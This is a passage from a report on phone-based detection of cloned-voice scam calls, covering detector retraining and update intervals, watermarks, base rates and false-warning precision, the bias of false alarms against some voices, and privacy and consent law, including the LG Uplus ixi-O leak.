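Prokeš and colleagues tested four detectors on three collections, with and without a monitor that sends recordings for review. In the worst case, the detector alone accepted 61.7% of synthetic clips as genuine. With the monitor, 0.02% were accepted without review, and this share stayed below 1% in all twelve combinations of detector and collection. However, the monitor sent between 18% and almost 100% of recordings for review. Genuine speech also drifts, because of new microphones, codecs and recording conditions.

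A phone has no reviewer to check unfamiliar calls, and the mother can't do much with a message that her son's voice is "unfamiliar". The method may be more useful for planning updates. If the share of unfamiliar calls rises across many phones, the maintainer knows something has changed, though the cause could be a popular new headset rather than a new generator.

### Collecting, retraining, shrinking and sending

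Once a maintainer suspects a new generator, they need samples of its speech. Anyone can download an open-source generator or pay for a commercial one and produce as many samples as they need. Samples from a generator that only criminals have are harder to get, since they would have to come from victims' calls, which conflicts with the promise that audio stays on the phone. The maintainer should then send the samples through real phone calls, because this helped a lot in Microsoft's tests.

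Wang, Ge and Yamagishi measured how much speech a large detector needs for retraining. They used different amounts of synthetic speech, always with an equal amount of genuine speech, and tested the detector on the latest group of generators. Without retraining, its EER was 6.42%.

| Synthetic speech added | From the latest generators | From the group before | From the earliest group |
|---|---|---|---|
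| 0.5 hours | 6.35% | 6.37% | 6.38% |
| 2 hours | 5.36% | 5.64% | 6.39% |
| 4 hours | 2.23% | 3.22% | 5.92% |
| 8 hours | 0.57% | 1.52% | 3.99% |

Half an hour made almost no difference, but eight hours removed about 90% of the error. Speech from slightly older generators worked nearly as well, perhaps because they use similar techniques. Even speech from the earliest group helped a little, though part of that gain may have come from the added genuine speech, which came from the same source as the genuine speech in the test. The training and test clips may also share speakers, so a detector may not reach 0.57% with unfamiliar callers.

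Variety in the training data matters more than volume. Huang, Mao and Qian (2025) found in *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* that training on 2,500 clips from each of 16 generators gave better results overall than training on many more clips from fewer generators. In another test, about 200 hours chosen evenly from many sources gave an average equal error rate of 2.77%, compared with 3.29% for the full 6,400 hours without balancing.

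An update can also make a detector worse. The detector may lose its ability to recognize older generators, which fraudsters can still use. *Continual Audio Deepfake Detection via Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) proposes preserving this ability without keeping the old clips, by making substitutes from genuine speech. Adding new generators can also increase errors on other collections of clips. When the AUDETER team retrained one detector on all 21 of its systems, the EER on clips of public figures fell from 10.5% to 2.0%, but on another collection it rose from 11.9% to 27.7%. The team attributed the rise to generators with unusually strong traces, which the detector had learned at the expense of more general signs. Introducing two of these generators only in a second round of training cut the EER on that collection to 6.3%. Every update therefore needs testing on old generators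 and other collections as well as on the new generator.

The retrained model then has to fit on a phone. The developer can shrink it by quantization or train a small model to imitate the large one's scores, but either method may lose some accuracy. Huang and colleagues trained two sizes of detector on the same data and tested them on clips from the commercial generator Qwen3. The 965-million-parameter version caught 87% of the clips, and the 317-million-parameter version caught 56%. RawNet2, with 25 million parameters, still had an EER of 27% on clips of public figures after training on AUDETER, while the much larger XLS-R-SLS reached 1.9%. A phone maker should therefore test the small model that customers will get rather than the large one it came from.

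Sending the update may be the easiest part of keeping a detector current. AUDETER's second round of training changed only the classifier and about 100,000 parameters in small add-ons to the speech model. Such an update would be a tiny download if the rest of the model were already on the phone. The detector's maker can send it to a small share of phones first and stop if warnings suddenly increase.

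### How often to update

None of the studies described here measured how long it took after a voice generator's release for an updated detector to catch it reliably. Hong and colleagues state that new designs appear monthly while retraining takes "months or years", but give no measurements. Retraining on eight hours of speech shouldn't take nearly that long, so most of the delay probably comes from noticing the generator, testing the update and getting people to install it.

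The closest evidence comes from images and video. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested versions of their own company's detector from different dates on recent generators. They report AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random fake higher than a random real item. On images, AUC was 0.842 for the November 2025 version, 0.891 for the January 2026 version and 0.902 for the April version. On video, it rose from 0.864 to 0.936 over about the same period. The later versions had been trained on some of the generators used in the test, as an updated product would be. The April version also flagged 92% of synthetic images made more than two months after its release, and that rate changed little over three weeks, so a detector may still be useful after a few months without an update.

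A worked example shows what the interval might mean for calls. Suppose a detector catches 88% of clones from known generators, about the share of injected voices that Microsoft's best detector caught, and 50% from new ones. If 30% of clones come from new generators, it catches

0.70 × 88% + 0.30 × 50% = 76.6%

Suppose the share of clones made by new generators grows by five percentage points each month, reaching 30% six months after an update. The table shows the average share of clones caught between updates. In the last column, each update covers only generators that existed two months before it reached the phone.

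| Time between updates | Caught just before the next update, no delay | Average, no delay | Average, two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 86.1% | 87.1% | 83.3% |
| 3 months | 82.3% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| 6 months | 76.6% | 82.3% | 78.5% |
| 12 months | 65.2% | 76.6% | 72.8% |

Updating quarterly instead of yearly raises the average by almost nine points, but updating monthly adds only two more. Removing the two-month delay adds almost four, so a company that already updates quarterly would gain more from removing the delay than from switching to monthly updates. The result also depends heavily on the 50% catch rate for clones from new generators. If that rate were 75%, the detector would still catch 84.1% of clones overall after six months without an update.

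The growth rate is invented, and fraudsters don't choose generators at random. A gang that finds one the detector misses can use it for every call, leaving its victims with the 50% rate or worse. Fraudsters may also alter audio to mislead a detector, so an update can't guarantee 88% even for known generators.

### Detectors that have kept up

Well-maintained detectors do better than the results for old ones suggest. Huang and colleagues tested theirs on nine commercial speech services, with 5,000 clips from each in English and Chinese. It caught 96% of the clips on average, compared with 86% for an earlier detector with twice as many parameters and six times as much training data. The earlier detector caught only 40% of the clips from Qwen3. But the test contained no genuine speech, so it didn't measure false alarms.

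Training on varied generators also helps a detector with unfamiliar ones. AUDETER trained XLS-R-SLS on ten of its systems and tested it on the others, using audiobook recordings. Its EER fell from 22.0% as downloaded to 1.8% after this training. The smaller RawNet2, trained the same way, improved only from 33.2% to 28.4%, so the benefit may not extend to models small enough for a cheap phone.

Detectors appear to have improved even more on the familiar clips of public figures, where Huang and colleagues reached an EER of 0.8%. Those clips date from 2022 or earlier, so the result mostly shows that detectors now handle older clones well. In the more current Podonos results, the leading commercial detectors made very few errors, while most open ones were near chance. A buyer should ask a vendor when it last updated the detector, which generators it added, and how the phone version performed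 on generators released since then.

### Watermarks from generator companies

A company that sells synthetic speech can add a watermark to it, an inaudible pattern that software can recognise, and keep the same pattern when it improves the voice. A phone programmed to detect the pattern could then recognise speech from a new version on the day of its release, before anyone has collected samples and retrained the detector. A watermark could also identify legitimate synthetic calls, such as automated appointment reminders.

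This works only if the company shares a way to check for the pattern, and the pattern survives the codec and, when the voice is played through a loudspeaker, the loudspeaker and the room. A pattern that relies on frequencies above 7 kHz would not reach the mother's phone.

The larger gap is in open-source generators. All 11 text-to-speech systems in AUDETER are open source, including F5-TTS and Spark-TTS, the two that XLS-R-SLS handled worst. Even if the developers include a watermark, a user who runs the code on their own computer can remove the step that adds it. The same goes for open voice-conversion software and anything criminals build themselves. A watermark is therefore good evidence that a voice is synthetic, but its absence is almost no evidence that the voice is real, so the phone still needs a voice detector for the callers most likely to avoid watermarks.

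## Setting the alarm and counting false warnings

Even an up-to-date detector will give mostly false warnings if very few calls contain a cloned voice. If a phone checks thousands of genuine calls for every clone, a false alarm rate of 1% produces many more false warnings than there are clones. How far a user can trust a warning therefore depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of calls that contain a cloned voice.

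### From error rates to precision

Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. Suppose a phone company's customers receive N calls, and a share b of them contain a cloned voice. A detector that flags a share d of cloned voices (100% minus the miss rate) gives N·b·d correct warnings. The remaining N·(1 − b) calls are genuine, and at a false alarm rate f they lead to N·(1 − b)·f false warnings. Dividing the correct warnings by all warnings cancels N:

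precision = b·d / (b·d + (1 − b)·f)

Figures from the Korean carrier KT provide a rough stand-in for b. KT estimates that its app prevented 3,000 scams in more than 46.8 million calls in 2025, according to Kim in *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*. That is about 6 per 100,000 calls. The figure counts scams rather than cloned voices, and many of the callers were probably human. It also excludes scams the app missed.

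Microsoft's best detector caught 88.2% of injected voices (d) at a false alarm rate of 1% (f). If all 3,000 scams had used clones, it would have flagged 2,646 of them, along with about 468,000 genuine calls, so one warning in 178 would have been right. If a tenth of the scams had used a synthetic voice, the share assumed in the high loss estimate, about one warning in 1,770 would have been right.

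A user who gets five calls a day would see about 18 false warnings a year and a correct one about once a decade. The table shows how this changes with the false alarm rate, assuming the detector still catches 88.2% of clones.

| False alarm rate per call | Warnings that are correct | False warnings for this user |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 18 a year |
| 0.1% | 5% | about 2 a year |
| 0.01% | 36% | one in 5 to 6 years |
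| 0.0057% | 50% | one in about 10 years |

The last row comes from setting false and correct warnings equal, which gives f = b·d / (1 − b), or one false alarm in about 17,700 genuine calls. To be 95% confident that a detector is this good, testers would need about 53,000 genuine calls with no false alarms. The table also overstates the detector's performance, because the detector would miss more clones at a threshold strict enough for the lower rows.

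Catching more clones would barely make the warnings more reliable. If the detector caught every clone at the same false alarm rate, one warning in 157 would be right instead of one in 178. Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026), in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, give a similar example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1% of legitimate conversations. Its precision, the share of its interruptions that are correct, is 47.6% when one conversation in 100 is an attack, 8.3% at one in 1,000 and 0.9% at one in 10,000. At one in 1,000, wrongly interrupting only 0.1% of legitimate conversations raises precision to 47.4%.

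*Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) revisits Stefan Axelsson's argument, in a 2000 paper, that software for detecting network break-ins needs a very low false alarm rate to be effective. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) makes the same point about video, where fakes may be rarer than one in a million.

### One call, many scores

The f in the formula is the false alarm rate for a whole call, which repeated scoring pushes well above the rate per window, as in the earlier example of the son's 90-second call. With 60 windows at 0.1% each and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is

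1 − 0.999^60 = 5.8%

If the phone warned at the first high score, the user with five calls a day would see about 106 false warnings a year. To keep the false-warning rate at 0.0057% per call, the rate per window would have to be about one in a million.

Windows from a real call are not independent, since they share a speaker, a microphone and a phone line, so the true figure is lower than 5.8%. But correlated errors repeatedly affect the same people. In the extreme case, the detector flags every window from one caller in 1,000 and none from the other 999. The average rate per window is still 0.1%, but that one caller's family gets a warning every time he phones.

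### What KT's accuracy figures measure

KT reported its accuracy as 90.3% for the first three months of 2025 and 97.2% for the last three. If accuracy meant the share of all calls judged correctly, a 2.8% error rate would misjudge about 1.3 million calls a year, compared with 3,000 scams.

KT's 90.3% figure is probably closer to precision, the share of warnings that are correct. Asiae's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that KT calculated it from 1,528 calls that the app had flagged in its first two months. A Korean report quoted in Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones* describes these as the "verifiable" ones. KT matched only 392 of them, or 26%, to a police blacklist or to callers posing as police or prosecutors. The share of correct warnings could therefore be from 26% to 90%, or lower if the flagged calls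 that KT couldn't verify were mostly harmless.

Commsrisk complains that KT admitted to false alarms without saying how many legitimate calls it had flagged. If the 3,000 scams were the year's correct warnings, there were roughly 8,700 false warnings (0.019% of calls) at a precision of 26%, or 320 (0.0007%) at 90%.

Both rates are far below 1%, probably because KT's app began by analysing what callers say and only added a voice detector in July. Few genuine callers claim to be a prosecutor and ask for a bank transfer, but any genuine voice may sound synthetic on a bad line.

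The base rate is uncertain. KT claimed to have prevented about 71 billion won in losses across 14.6 million calls in the first half of 2025, according to Asiae's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*. KT had calculated an earlier estimate by multiplying confirmed scams by an average loss of 41 million won. If it used the same method here, it counted about 1,730 scams, or 12 per 100,000 calls. That is twice the rate for the whole year, and it would make one warning in 97 correct instead of one in 178.

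### Whose voices get flagged

Callers whose phones or apps clean up their speech are at particular risk of false warnings. *AUDDT* processed genuine recordings with five speech-enhancement systems and ran the Wav2Vec2-AASIST detector on the results. The detector flagged 82% of the cleaned recordings as fake, and 98% of one collection of genuine speech that a vocoder had rebuilt without changing the words.

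These results come from a single research detector, trained only on data from 2019 and used at a fixed threshold of 0.5. Some of the enhancement systems also regenerate much of the speech, which a phone's ordinary noise suppression may not do. A newer detector trained on enhanced speech could do much better. Still, the caller usually doesn't know how his phone changes his voice, so he can't fix the problem himself.

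The evidence on accents is mixed. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors on about 0.9 million genuine English recordings made by volunteers. Almost all had higher false alarm rates for South Asian and Australian speakers. With Wav2Vec2-AASIST, the rate for South Asian women was about 52 percentage points higher than for Canadian women, but among men, its lowest rate was for Australians. The *AUDDT* team found the same detector 96% accurate on a collection of accented speech, though that figure combines genuine and fake clips and could hide false alarms.

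Yadav and colleagues also conclude that most detectors make more errors on teenagers and people in their sixties, but the pattern in their tables is less consistent. At one threshold, Wav2Vec2-AASIST flagged teenage girls most often and women in their sixties least often. These results show that large gaps are possible, but the six detectors are old and one of them flagged every genuine recording, so they are a poor guide to the size of the gap in a current product.

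Some of the gaps probably come from the training data. In *DeepFense*, five detectors trained on a 2019 collection had higher EERs for women. When the same designs were trained on a collection in which 81% of the clips were of women, they all had higher EERs for men. More balanced training data may therefore reduce these gaps. *SCDF* (2025) reports that detectors also missed synthetic speech more often in older people's voices.

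Illness can change how a person speaks, and detectors trained on healthy voices may fail on such speech, according to *HCFD* (2026). Yadav and colleagues found a higher average false alarm rate for people who stutter than for fluent speakers. However, the stuttering recordings came from a separate collection, so differences in recording quality may explain part of the gap.

If someone who has lost the ability to speak phones her family through a synthetic voice, a test counts a warning about the call as a success because a machine did produce the voice, even though she is not committing fraud. The same is true when an AI assistant calls to confirm a dental appointment. Suppose one call in 1,000 uses a synthetic voice for a legitimate purpose. Even a detector that identified every synthetic voice correctly would then flag about 46,800 harmless calls in KT's total, compared with at most 3,000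 scams. Only about 6% of its warnings would be useful, and that share would fall as more businesses adopted AI callers.

### Ignored warnings and refused emergencies

If only one warning in 178 were correct, the mother would probably stop reading them long before a real one came.

Banks also receive alarms that are mostly wrong, and they don't act on all of them. *Voice phishing cases detected by major banks double in 2025* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the fraud detection systems of five large Korean banks flagged 1.11 million transactions as possible voice phishing. The banks took temporary measures against 157,000, about one in seven, and confirmed 8,760 as fraud. That is one in 127 of the flagged transactions and one in 18 of those they acted on. Some of the others may also have been fraudulent, since the banks confirmed fraud only where they had intervened. These figures cover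 transactions rather than calls, but they show how an institution can filter out weak alarms before disturbing a customer. The mother's phone has to do this filtering itself because she has no fraud department.

KT multiplied its 392 confirmed scams by the average loss of 41 million won to estimate that it had prevented about 16 billion won in losses. This assumes that every scam would have succeeded without a warning and that every warning worked, though some people may have ignored theirs. Ho and colleagues suggest the better method of staging the same scams with and without the defence and comparing how many people comply. Such a trial should last long enough for people to receive several false warnings, because they may pay less attention to later warnings than to the first.

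A false warning can also do harm when someone believes it. Suppose the son has been in an accident, has lost his phone and calls from a hospital desk. If the mother hangs up but can reach the hospital on its public number, she loses a few minutes. If he is instead stranded abroad with a borrowed phone, she may have no way to call back, and he may go without money, medicine or a lawyer.

Detectors may also be less reliable on such calls, because fear changes the voice. Chen and Koppisetti (2026), in *Too Emotional to Be Fake?*, tested seven detectors on speech with a steady emotion and speech in which the emotion changed partway through. On one collection of recorded conversations, two detectors flagged 18.6 to 24.4 percentage points more of the genuine speech when the emotion changed. This is weak evidence, since both detectors did worse than chance on that collection, and two others scored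 the genuine speech as less likely to be fake when the emotion changed.

Their result for synthetic speech is more consistent. On clips modelled on emotional monologues from online videos, all seven detectors missed more synthetic voices when the emotion changed, with increases of 9.7 to 25.3 points. All seven were trained on the same 2019 collection, so newer detectors may do better. But a test for family emergencies should include frightened voices, both real and cloned.

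### Ways to reduce false warnings

The most direct way to improve precision is to check fewer harmless calls. The table applies three restrictions to KT's 46.8 million calls, again assuming that all 3,000 scams used clones. The shares in brackets are invented, and the calculation assumes that the voice detector's errors are unrelated to the restrictions.

| When the phone warns about a synthetic voice | Scams flagged | Genuine calls flagged | Correct warnings |
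|---|---|---|---|
| On any call | 2,646 | 468,000 | 0.6% |
| Only if the number is unknown (20% of genuine calls, 90% of scams) | 2,381 | 93,600 | 2.5% |
| Only if the caller mentions money (2% of genuine calls, 95% of scams) | 2,514 | 9,400 | 21% |
| Only if a conversation detector also flags the call (0.5% of genuine calls, 90% of scams) | 2,381 | 2,300 | 50% |

Checking only unknown numbers, as Samsung does, skips a clone that calls from the son's spoofed number. It can also cause a false warning when the son himself calls from the hospital, because the hospital's number is unknown to her phone.

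Waiting until the caller mentions money works better in this example. Ho and colleagues likewise point out that checking only high-value decisions raises the base rate and therefore precision. But the phone has to analyse what people say as well as how they sound, and the warning comes later in the call. A fraudster can also avoid mentioning money by asking the mother to phone "his lawyer", who asks for it in a human voice.

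Alerting only when both detectors flag a call gives the best precision in the table, but it misses any clone making a request that the conversation detector doesn't flag. The two detectors may also make mistakes on the same calls. Asiae reports that KT's early false alarms included ordinary calls about bills and payment collection. If a company makes such calls with a synthetic voice, both detectors will flag them, and precision will be well below 50%.

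A buyer should ask how an app combines its detectors. An app that warns when either detector in the example flags a call would catch almost 99% of the scams, but only one in 237 of its warnings would be correct.

*KT, AI로 보이스피싱 잡는다…고객보호 브랜드 '안심365' 선봬* (차, 2026) reports that KT released a version in November 2026 that combines more signals. It considers the words, the speaker's identity and signs of a synthetic voice, as well as the caller's speed and tone. Speed and tone may help detect a fraudster who is pressing the victim to hurry, but a son who has just crashed his car may also talk fast and sound strange. The app also explains why it has given a warning, which could help the mother judge it. For example, she could discount "this voice may be computer-generated" if she knows the caller uses a speech device.

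Changing the wording can make each false warning less harmful, though it doesn't reduce their number. Samsung's app has two levels, "Suspicious" and "Warning", according to Asia Business Daily. A message such as "This voice may be synthetic. Call your son back on his usual number" gives the mother something to do, and calling back does little harm if the warning is wrong. Ho and colleagues argue that during a call, an easy way to verify the caller helps more than a confidence score. But a mild message is easier to ignore, especially while someone is crying on the line.

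### When a warning is worth giving

A low precision doesn't by itself make a warning a bad idea, because losing one's savings is much worse than reading an unnecessary message. Let p be the probability that a particular call is a cloned-voice scam. Let L be the average loss from such a call without a warning, including the many calls that fail, and h the share of that loss that a warning prevents. Let C be the average cost of a false warning. Warning the user saves p·h·L on average and costs (1 − p)·C, so the phone should warn when p·h·L is greater than (1 − p)·C. Solving for p gives

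p > C / (C + h·L)

The next table uses invented costs and a loss of $1,000 per scam call.

| Situation | Cost of a false warning (C) | Loss a correct warning prevents (h·L) | Warn if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief message, and half the loss prevented | $1 | $500 | 0.2% |
| Brief message that most people ignore | $1 | $100 | 1.0% |
| Brief message, counting refused emergencies | $6 | $500 | 1.2% |
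| Phone cuts off the call | $100 | $1,000 | 9.1% |

One warning in 178 is correct, so the average p among flagged calls is about 0.6%. In the first row, the 177 false warnings cost $177 and the correct one saves $500, so the detector is worth having even though almost all its warnings are false. In the second row, the false warnings still cost $177, but the correct one saves only $100. Warning fatigue can therefore make a useful detector worse than having none, even if its error rates stay the same.

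The third row adds $5 for refused emergencies. It assumes that one false warning in 1,000 interrupts a real emergency, that the mother refuses to help in one in ten of those cases, and that each refusal causes $50,000 of harm. These rare cases account for most of the cost of a false warning, so a developer who counts only annoyance will set the threshold too low. A better estimate would require finding out what happened after falsely flagged calls.

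Cutting off a call needs much stronger evidence than showing a message, which is a good reason to have two levels of warning, each with its own threshold. Ho and colleagues similarly suggest that more false alarms can be acceptable when an alarm prompts a callback before a large transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

To apply the rule, the developer has to convert the detector's score into p, which also depends on how rare scams are. Suppose that in a test where half the voices are synthetic, 99% of the voices that score 0.99 are synthetic. That score is then 99 times as common among synthetic voices as among genuine ones. In KT's calls, genuine calls outnumber scams by about 15,600 to one, so the odds that a call with this score is a scam are 99 to 15,600, which is a probability of about 0.6% rather than 99%.

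If r is the number of times more common a score is among clones than among genuine voices, the rule becomes

r > (C / (h·L)) · ((1 − b) / b)

r must be above 31 for the table's first row and above 187 for the third. The rule applies to each score separately, not to the average of all warnings. A detector can be worthwhile overall even if the warnings at its lowest flagged scores do more harm than good.

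Vendors can't choose this threshold well without knowing the buyer's costs and base rate, and their defaults vary widely. Reality Defender's system flagged more than half of the genuine Podonos clips, while Corsound AI's flagged 1.0%, according to *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

The phone can also use a different threshold for each kind of call instead of ignoring some calls. With the third row's costs and the invented shares used earlier, r needs to be only about 4 once a caller has mentioned money, but about 1,500 for a call that appears to come from a saved contact. Even then, an obvious clone calling from the son's spoofed number could trigger a warning. To use that higher threshold, the developer would have to show that fewer than one genuine call in 1,500 scores that high, which takes at least 4,500 genuine test calls without a false alarm.

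## Protecting privacy when a phone analyses calls

Because cloned voices are rare, nearly all the speech that a detector analyses comes from people who have done nothing wrong. A user can agree to this analysis by turning the detector on, but the relatives, friends and doctors they talk to usually haven't agreed and may not know that it is running. On-device processing keeps these people's voices off the app maker's servers, but the app may still store or send other information about the call.

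### What happens to the audio

The table follows the sound from the moment it reaches the phone. The last column assumes that all the analysis happens on the device.

| Stage | What exists | Who might still get it |
|---|---|---|
| Capture and buffer | A few seconds of speech | Malicious software on the phone |
| Analysis | Features of the sound, or a transcript | Anyone who can unlock the phone, if the app saves them |
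| Warning | A message, sound or vibration | People nearby, or relatives who receive an alert |
| Log | Number, time and verdict | Anyone with access to the phone or its backup |
| Report to the maker | Counts, verdicts or error logs | The maker, its contractors and anyone who breaks in |
| Training sample | Audio or text from the call | The same people, for as long as the maker keeps it |

The buffer is the easiest stage to protect. Two seconds of narrowband sound takes up 32 KB at 8,000 samples a second and two bytes per sample, and new sound soon overwrites it. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, Scam Detection processes call audio "ephemerally" and records nothing. Google (2024) had already promised that nobody could retrieve audio or a transcript after the call.

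Another feature on the same phone may keep what Scam Detection discards. Google's *Use Call Notes in Phone app* describes Call Notes, which transcribes and summarises calls and stores the contents on the phone. Local storage offers little protection if criminals control the phone. According to GSMA's *Case Study*, LG Uplus warns customers about malicious apps through the messaging service KakaoTalk because criminals can intercept text messages on an infected phone. They might be able to access call transcripts too.

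A voice detector has a privacy advantage over a conversation detector because it doesn't need a transcript. But the features it extracts from the audio aren't anonymous. A vocoder can turn a spectrogram back into speech, so an app should delete the features as promptly as the audio.

The detector's verdict alone can be sensitive. If a woman who has lost her voice uses a speech device to phone her family, a log that marks all her calls as "synthetic" reveals her disability.

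Makers also seem to receive more data than their promises about audio might suggest. KT checked flagged calls against a police blacklist, so it must have had the callers' numbers or some other record of the calls. Google's promise covers audio and transcripts, but the feature's help page, *Use Scam Detection*, leaves it unclear whether the phone also sends the verdict, the number or the user's tap on "Not a scam". For Call Screen, a different Google feature, *Keep your calls private* lists data that Google can collect without any audio: diagnostic logs, the phone numbers of businesses, a spam verdict on each number and times rounded to the nearest hour.

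Collecting training samples is harder to reconcile with privacy, because makers need new speech to keep a detector current. If nearly all warnings are false, nearly all the flagged calls that a maker uploaded would contain a genuine caller's voice. Getting permission from the phone's owner doesn't solve this, because the voice the maker wants is the caller's. Makers can avoid the problem by staging calls with volunteers, as Microsoft did.

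### The ixi-O leak

LG Uplus had promoted its call app, ixi-O, as secure because it processed voice data on the phone. On the evening of 2 December 2025, an employee working on improvements to the service misconfigured a server's cache, a temporary data store. For the next 15 hours, people who installed or reinstalled ixi-O could see information about other customers' calls. That month, the company had to explain which parts of the app ran on the phone.

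The leak exposed 36 customers' data to 101 other users, according to Asia Business Daily's *"On-Device AI, Supposedly Secure"... LG Uplus 'Iksio' Personal Information Leak*. Each customer's data was visible to between one and six people. The exposed data included the other party's phone number, the time of the call and a summary of the conversation. Although the 36 customers had signed up for the app, the people they spoke to may never have heard of it.

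LG Uplus learned of the leak at 10 a.m. on 3 December, when someone reported seeing summaries of other people's calls, according to the Korean news site Bizhankook. The company told South Korea's privacy regulator about the leak on 6 December. The government then planned tougher data-security rules for large companies, according to Maeil Business Newspaper's *Korea to tighten data-security rules after LG Uplus AI call-service leak*.

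On 10 December the company published a list of which features used its servers. Asia Business Daily's *LG Uplus: "Some Features Not Fully On-Device"* gives the details:

| Feature | Where it ran | What LG Uplus said it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-text and live subtitles | Phone | No call audio on its servers |
| Scam detection from the conversation | Phone | No call audio on its servers |
| Spoofed-voice detection | Phone | No call audio on its servers |
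| Call summaries | Server, from text made on the phone | Encrypted summaries for up to six months, with consent |

The leak therefore didn't involve the voice detector, and there is no sign that it exposed any audio. But the detector and the call summaries come in the same app, and someone who chose ixi-O for protection against cloned voices and also agreed to the summaries had the content of their calls on a server.

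Part of the statement seems to conflict with LG Uplus's privacy policy. The company said it deleted the text of a call as soon as it had made the summary. But Asia Business Daily found that, under the policy, full transcripts went to Google, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, which kept them for a year and a half so that LG Uplus could analyse them and improve the service. Perhaps the statement described only LG Uplus's own servers, or the policy allowed more than the company did. Either way, a customer who read only the statement would have been misled.

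LG Uplus promised to move every feature it could onto the phone, and it has since moved call summarising. Transcripts no longer need to go to a server to be summarised, but summaries could leak again if the company still backs them up so that customers can restore them on a new phone.

Researchers at Texas A&M University have questioned the reliability of the small language models that fit on phones. Dani (2025), in *SPIES Lab Research Cited in News Coverage on AI Security Breach*, writes that their study found these models more likely to leak personal information than server-based ones, and calls the finding prescient in light of the ixi-O incident. That description seems wrong, because the data leaked from a server cache rather than from a small model. The finding may matter more now that a model on the phone writes the summaries.

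### What 30 users feared

Some people dislike call analysis even when they know it happens on their own phone. A team mostly from the Korean university KAIST tested a prototype conversation detector on 30 Android users aged 19 to 53 (Park, Yoon and colleagues, *I know my data doesn't leave my phone, but still feel like being wiretapped*, 2025).

Each participant spent 20 minutes browsing, 20 watching videos and 20 playing games, and took a ten-minute call during each activity. The app ran its AI models during the calls for half the participants and did nothing for the rest, and participants didn't know which group they were in. The models analysed a stored audio clip instead of the participants' own conversations.

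The models made little difference to how satisfied people were with their phones, although more than half of those running them were less happy about overheating during games. In group interviews afterwards, the researchers explained that all the processing happened on the phone. Seventeen participants said they would recommend such an app to people they considered vulnerable, such as elderly parents. Thirteen were confident they would not fall for a scam themselves.

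Five participants still had privacy concerns. One knew that the app only converted conversations to text on the phone, but probably wouldn't use it. Another found the conversion unpleasant even if it caused no problem. A third said it might feel like being wiretapped, but admitted to exaggerating somewhat.

Park and colleagues suggest that these participants may not have fully understood on-device processing, and recommend on-screen messages explaining that data stays on the phone. But the first participant described the process correctly and still objected. A person can understand where the computing happens and still not want software to transcribe a conversation with a friend. Explanations won't remove that objection. A voice detector that makes no transcript might, but nobody in this study tried one.

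Five people out of 30 is also too few to estimate how common the concern is. The study included only the phones' owners, not the people who call them, and none of the owners was over 53.

### Consent in the United States

American federal law prohibits intercepting a phone call but generally allows it if one party consents. Someone who turns on a detector for their own calls is therefore probably within federal law. Even with that consent, a company could be liable if, for example, it sold the data it captured, according to comments the National Consumer Law Center filed with the Federal Communications Commission for 26 consumer, privacy and legal aid groups (NCLC, 2024).

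NCLC objects more strongly to detectors in a phone company's network. It argues that a court might find these illegal unless the caller or the recipient specifically consented for each call. Holding the audio only briefly may not help, because several federal appeals courts have treated information captured in real time as intercepted even if no one looks at it until later.

Some states, including California, Florida, Illinois, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, have stricter laws that require everyone on a call to consent to recording. NCLC argues that an app that analyses calls would also need the caller's consent in those states, and would have to tell the caller clearly what it does.

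It is unsettled whether this applies to a voice detector that scores the sound and keeps nothing. The maker could argue that the detector makes no recording, but that wouldn't be enough on its own in California, where the law also covers eavesdropping. The maker could also argue that the detector doesn't identify what anyone said. Federal law defines the contents of a call as information about its "substance, purport, or meaning", and a score for synthetic speech arguably contains none. The maker of a conversation detector can't argue this, because that kind of detector analyses the words.

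A court may also ask whether the software is the mother's own tool or a way for the maker to listen in. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge in California let a wiretapping claim over Google's call-centre software proceed because Google was allegedly capable of using the conversations for its own purposes. Under that reasoning, a detector that can't send audio to its maker should be easier to defend, but no court appears to have ruled on one.

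Laws on biometric data add another uncertainty. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect a "voiceprint", and lets people sue for $1,000 or more if they don't. A detector that only checks whether speech is synthetic doesn't need to identify anyone, so the features it uses may not count as a voiceprint. Matching callers against recordings of known criminals, as KT and LG Uplus do in South Korea, would be much harder to defend. On-device storage can also help. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple didn't possess or collect fingerprint and face data that stayed on its customers' devices. But those customers had chosen to use the feature, while callers haven't chosen to have their voices analysed.

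### Europe and South Korea

The European Union's ePrivacy Directive requires member states to ban listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the consent of "the users concerned". The plural suggests both people must agree. But the ban covers only interception by someone other than the users, so the need for consent again depends on whether the detector counts as the mother's tool or the maker's.

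The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) exempts purely personal and household activities. This exemption probably covers the mother, but it may not cover a company that provides the means of analysis. In a 2018 case about Jehovah's Witnesses' notes from door-to-door visits, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an organisation can be jointly responsible for personal data it never has access to. Such a company therefore can't assume that on-device processing puts it outside the GDPR. The regulation gives biometric data special protection when the purpose is to identify a person uniquely. As in Illinois, this is more relevant to matching criminals' voices than to detecting synthetic speech.

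Google offers Scam Detection in France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Spain, so it evidently believes that the feature can comply with these rules.

South Korean law allows people to record their own calls, and ixi-O offers call recording. But in 2002 the country's Supreme Court ruled that a third party who records a call needs the consent of both sides. If a court regarded the phone company as a third party, the customer's agreement wouldn't be enough. Korean companies therefore have a strong reason to keep the analysis on the customer's phone.

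### The FCC's inquiry

In August 2024 the FCC asked for comments on tools that analyse calls in real time to detect fraud or AI-generated voices. In *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls and Robotexts* (FCC, 2024), it called the privacy risks significant and asked whether callers should have to consent. It also noted that a fraudster could block detection by refusing.

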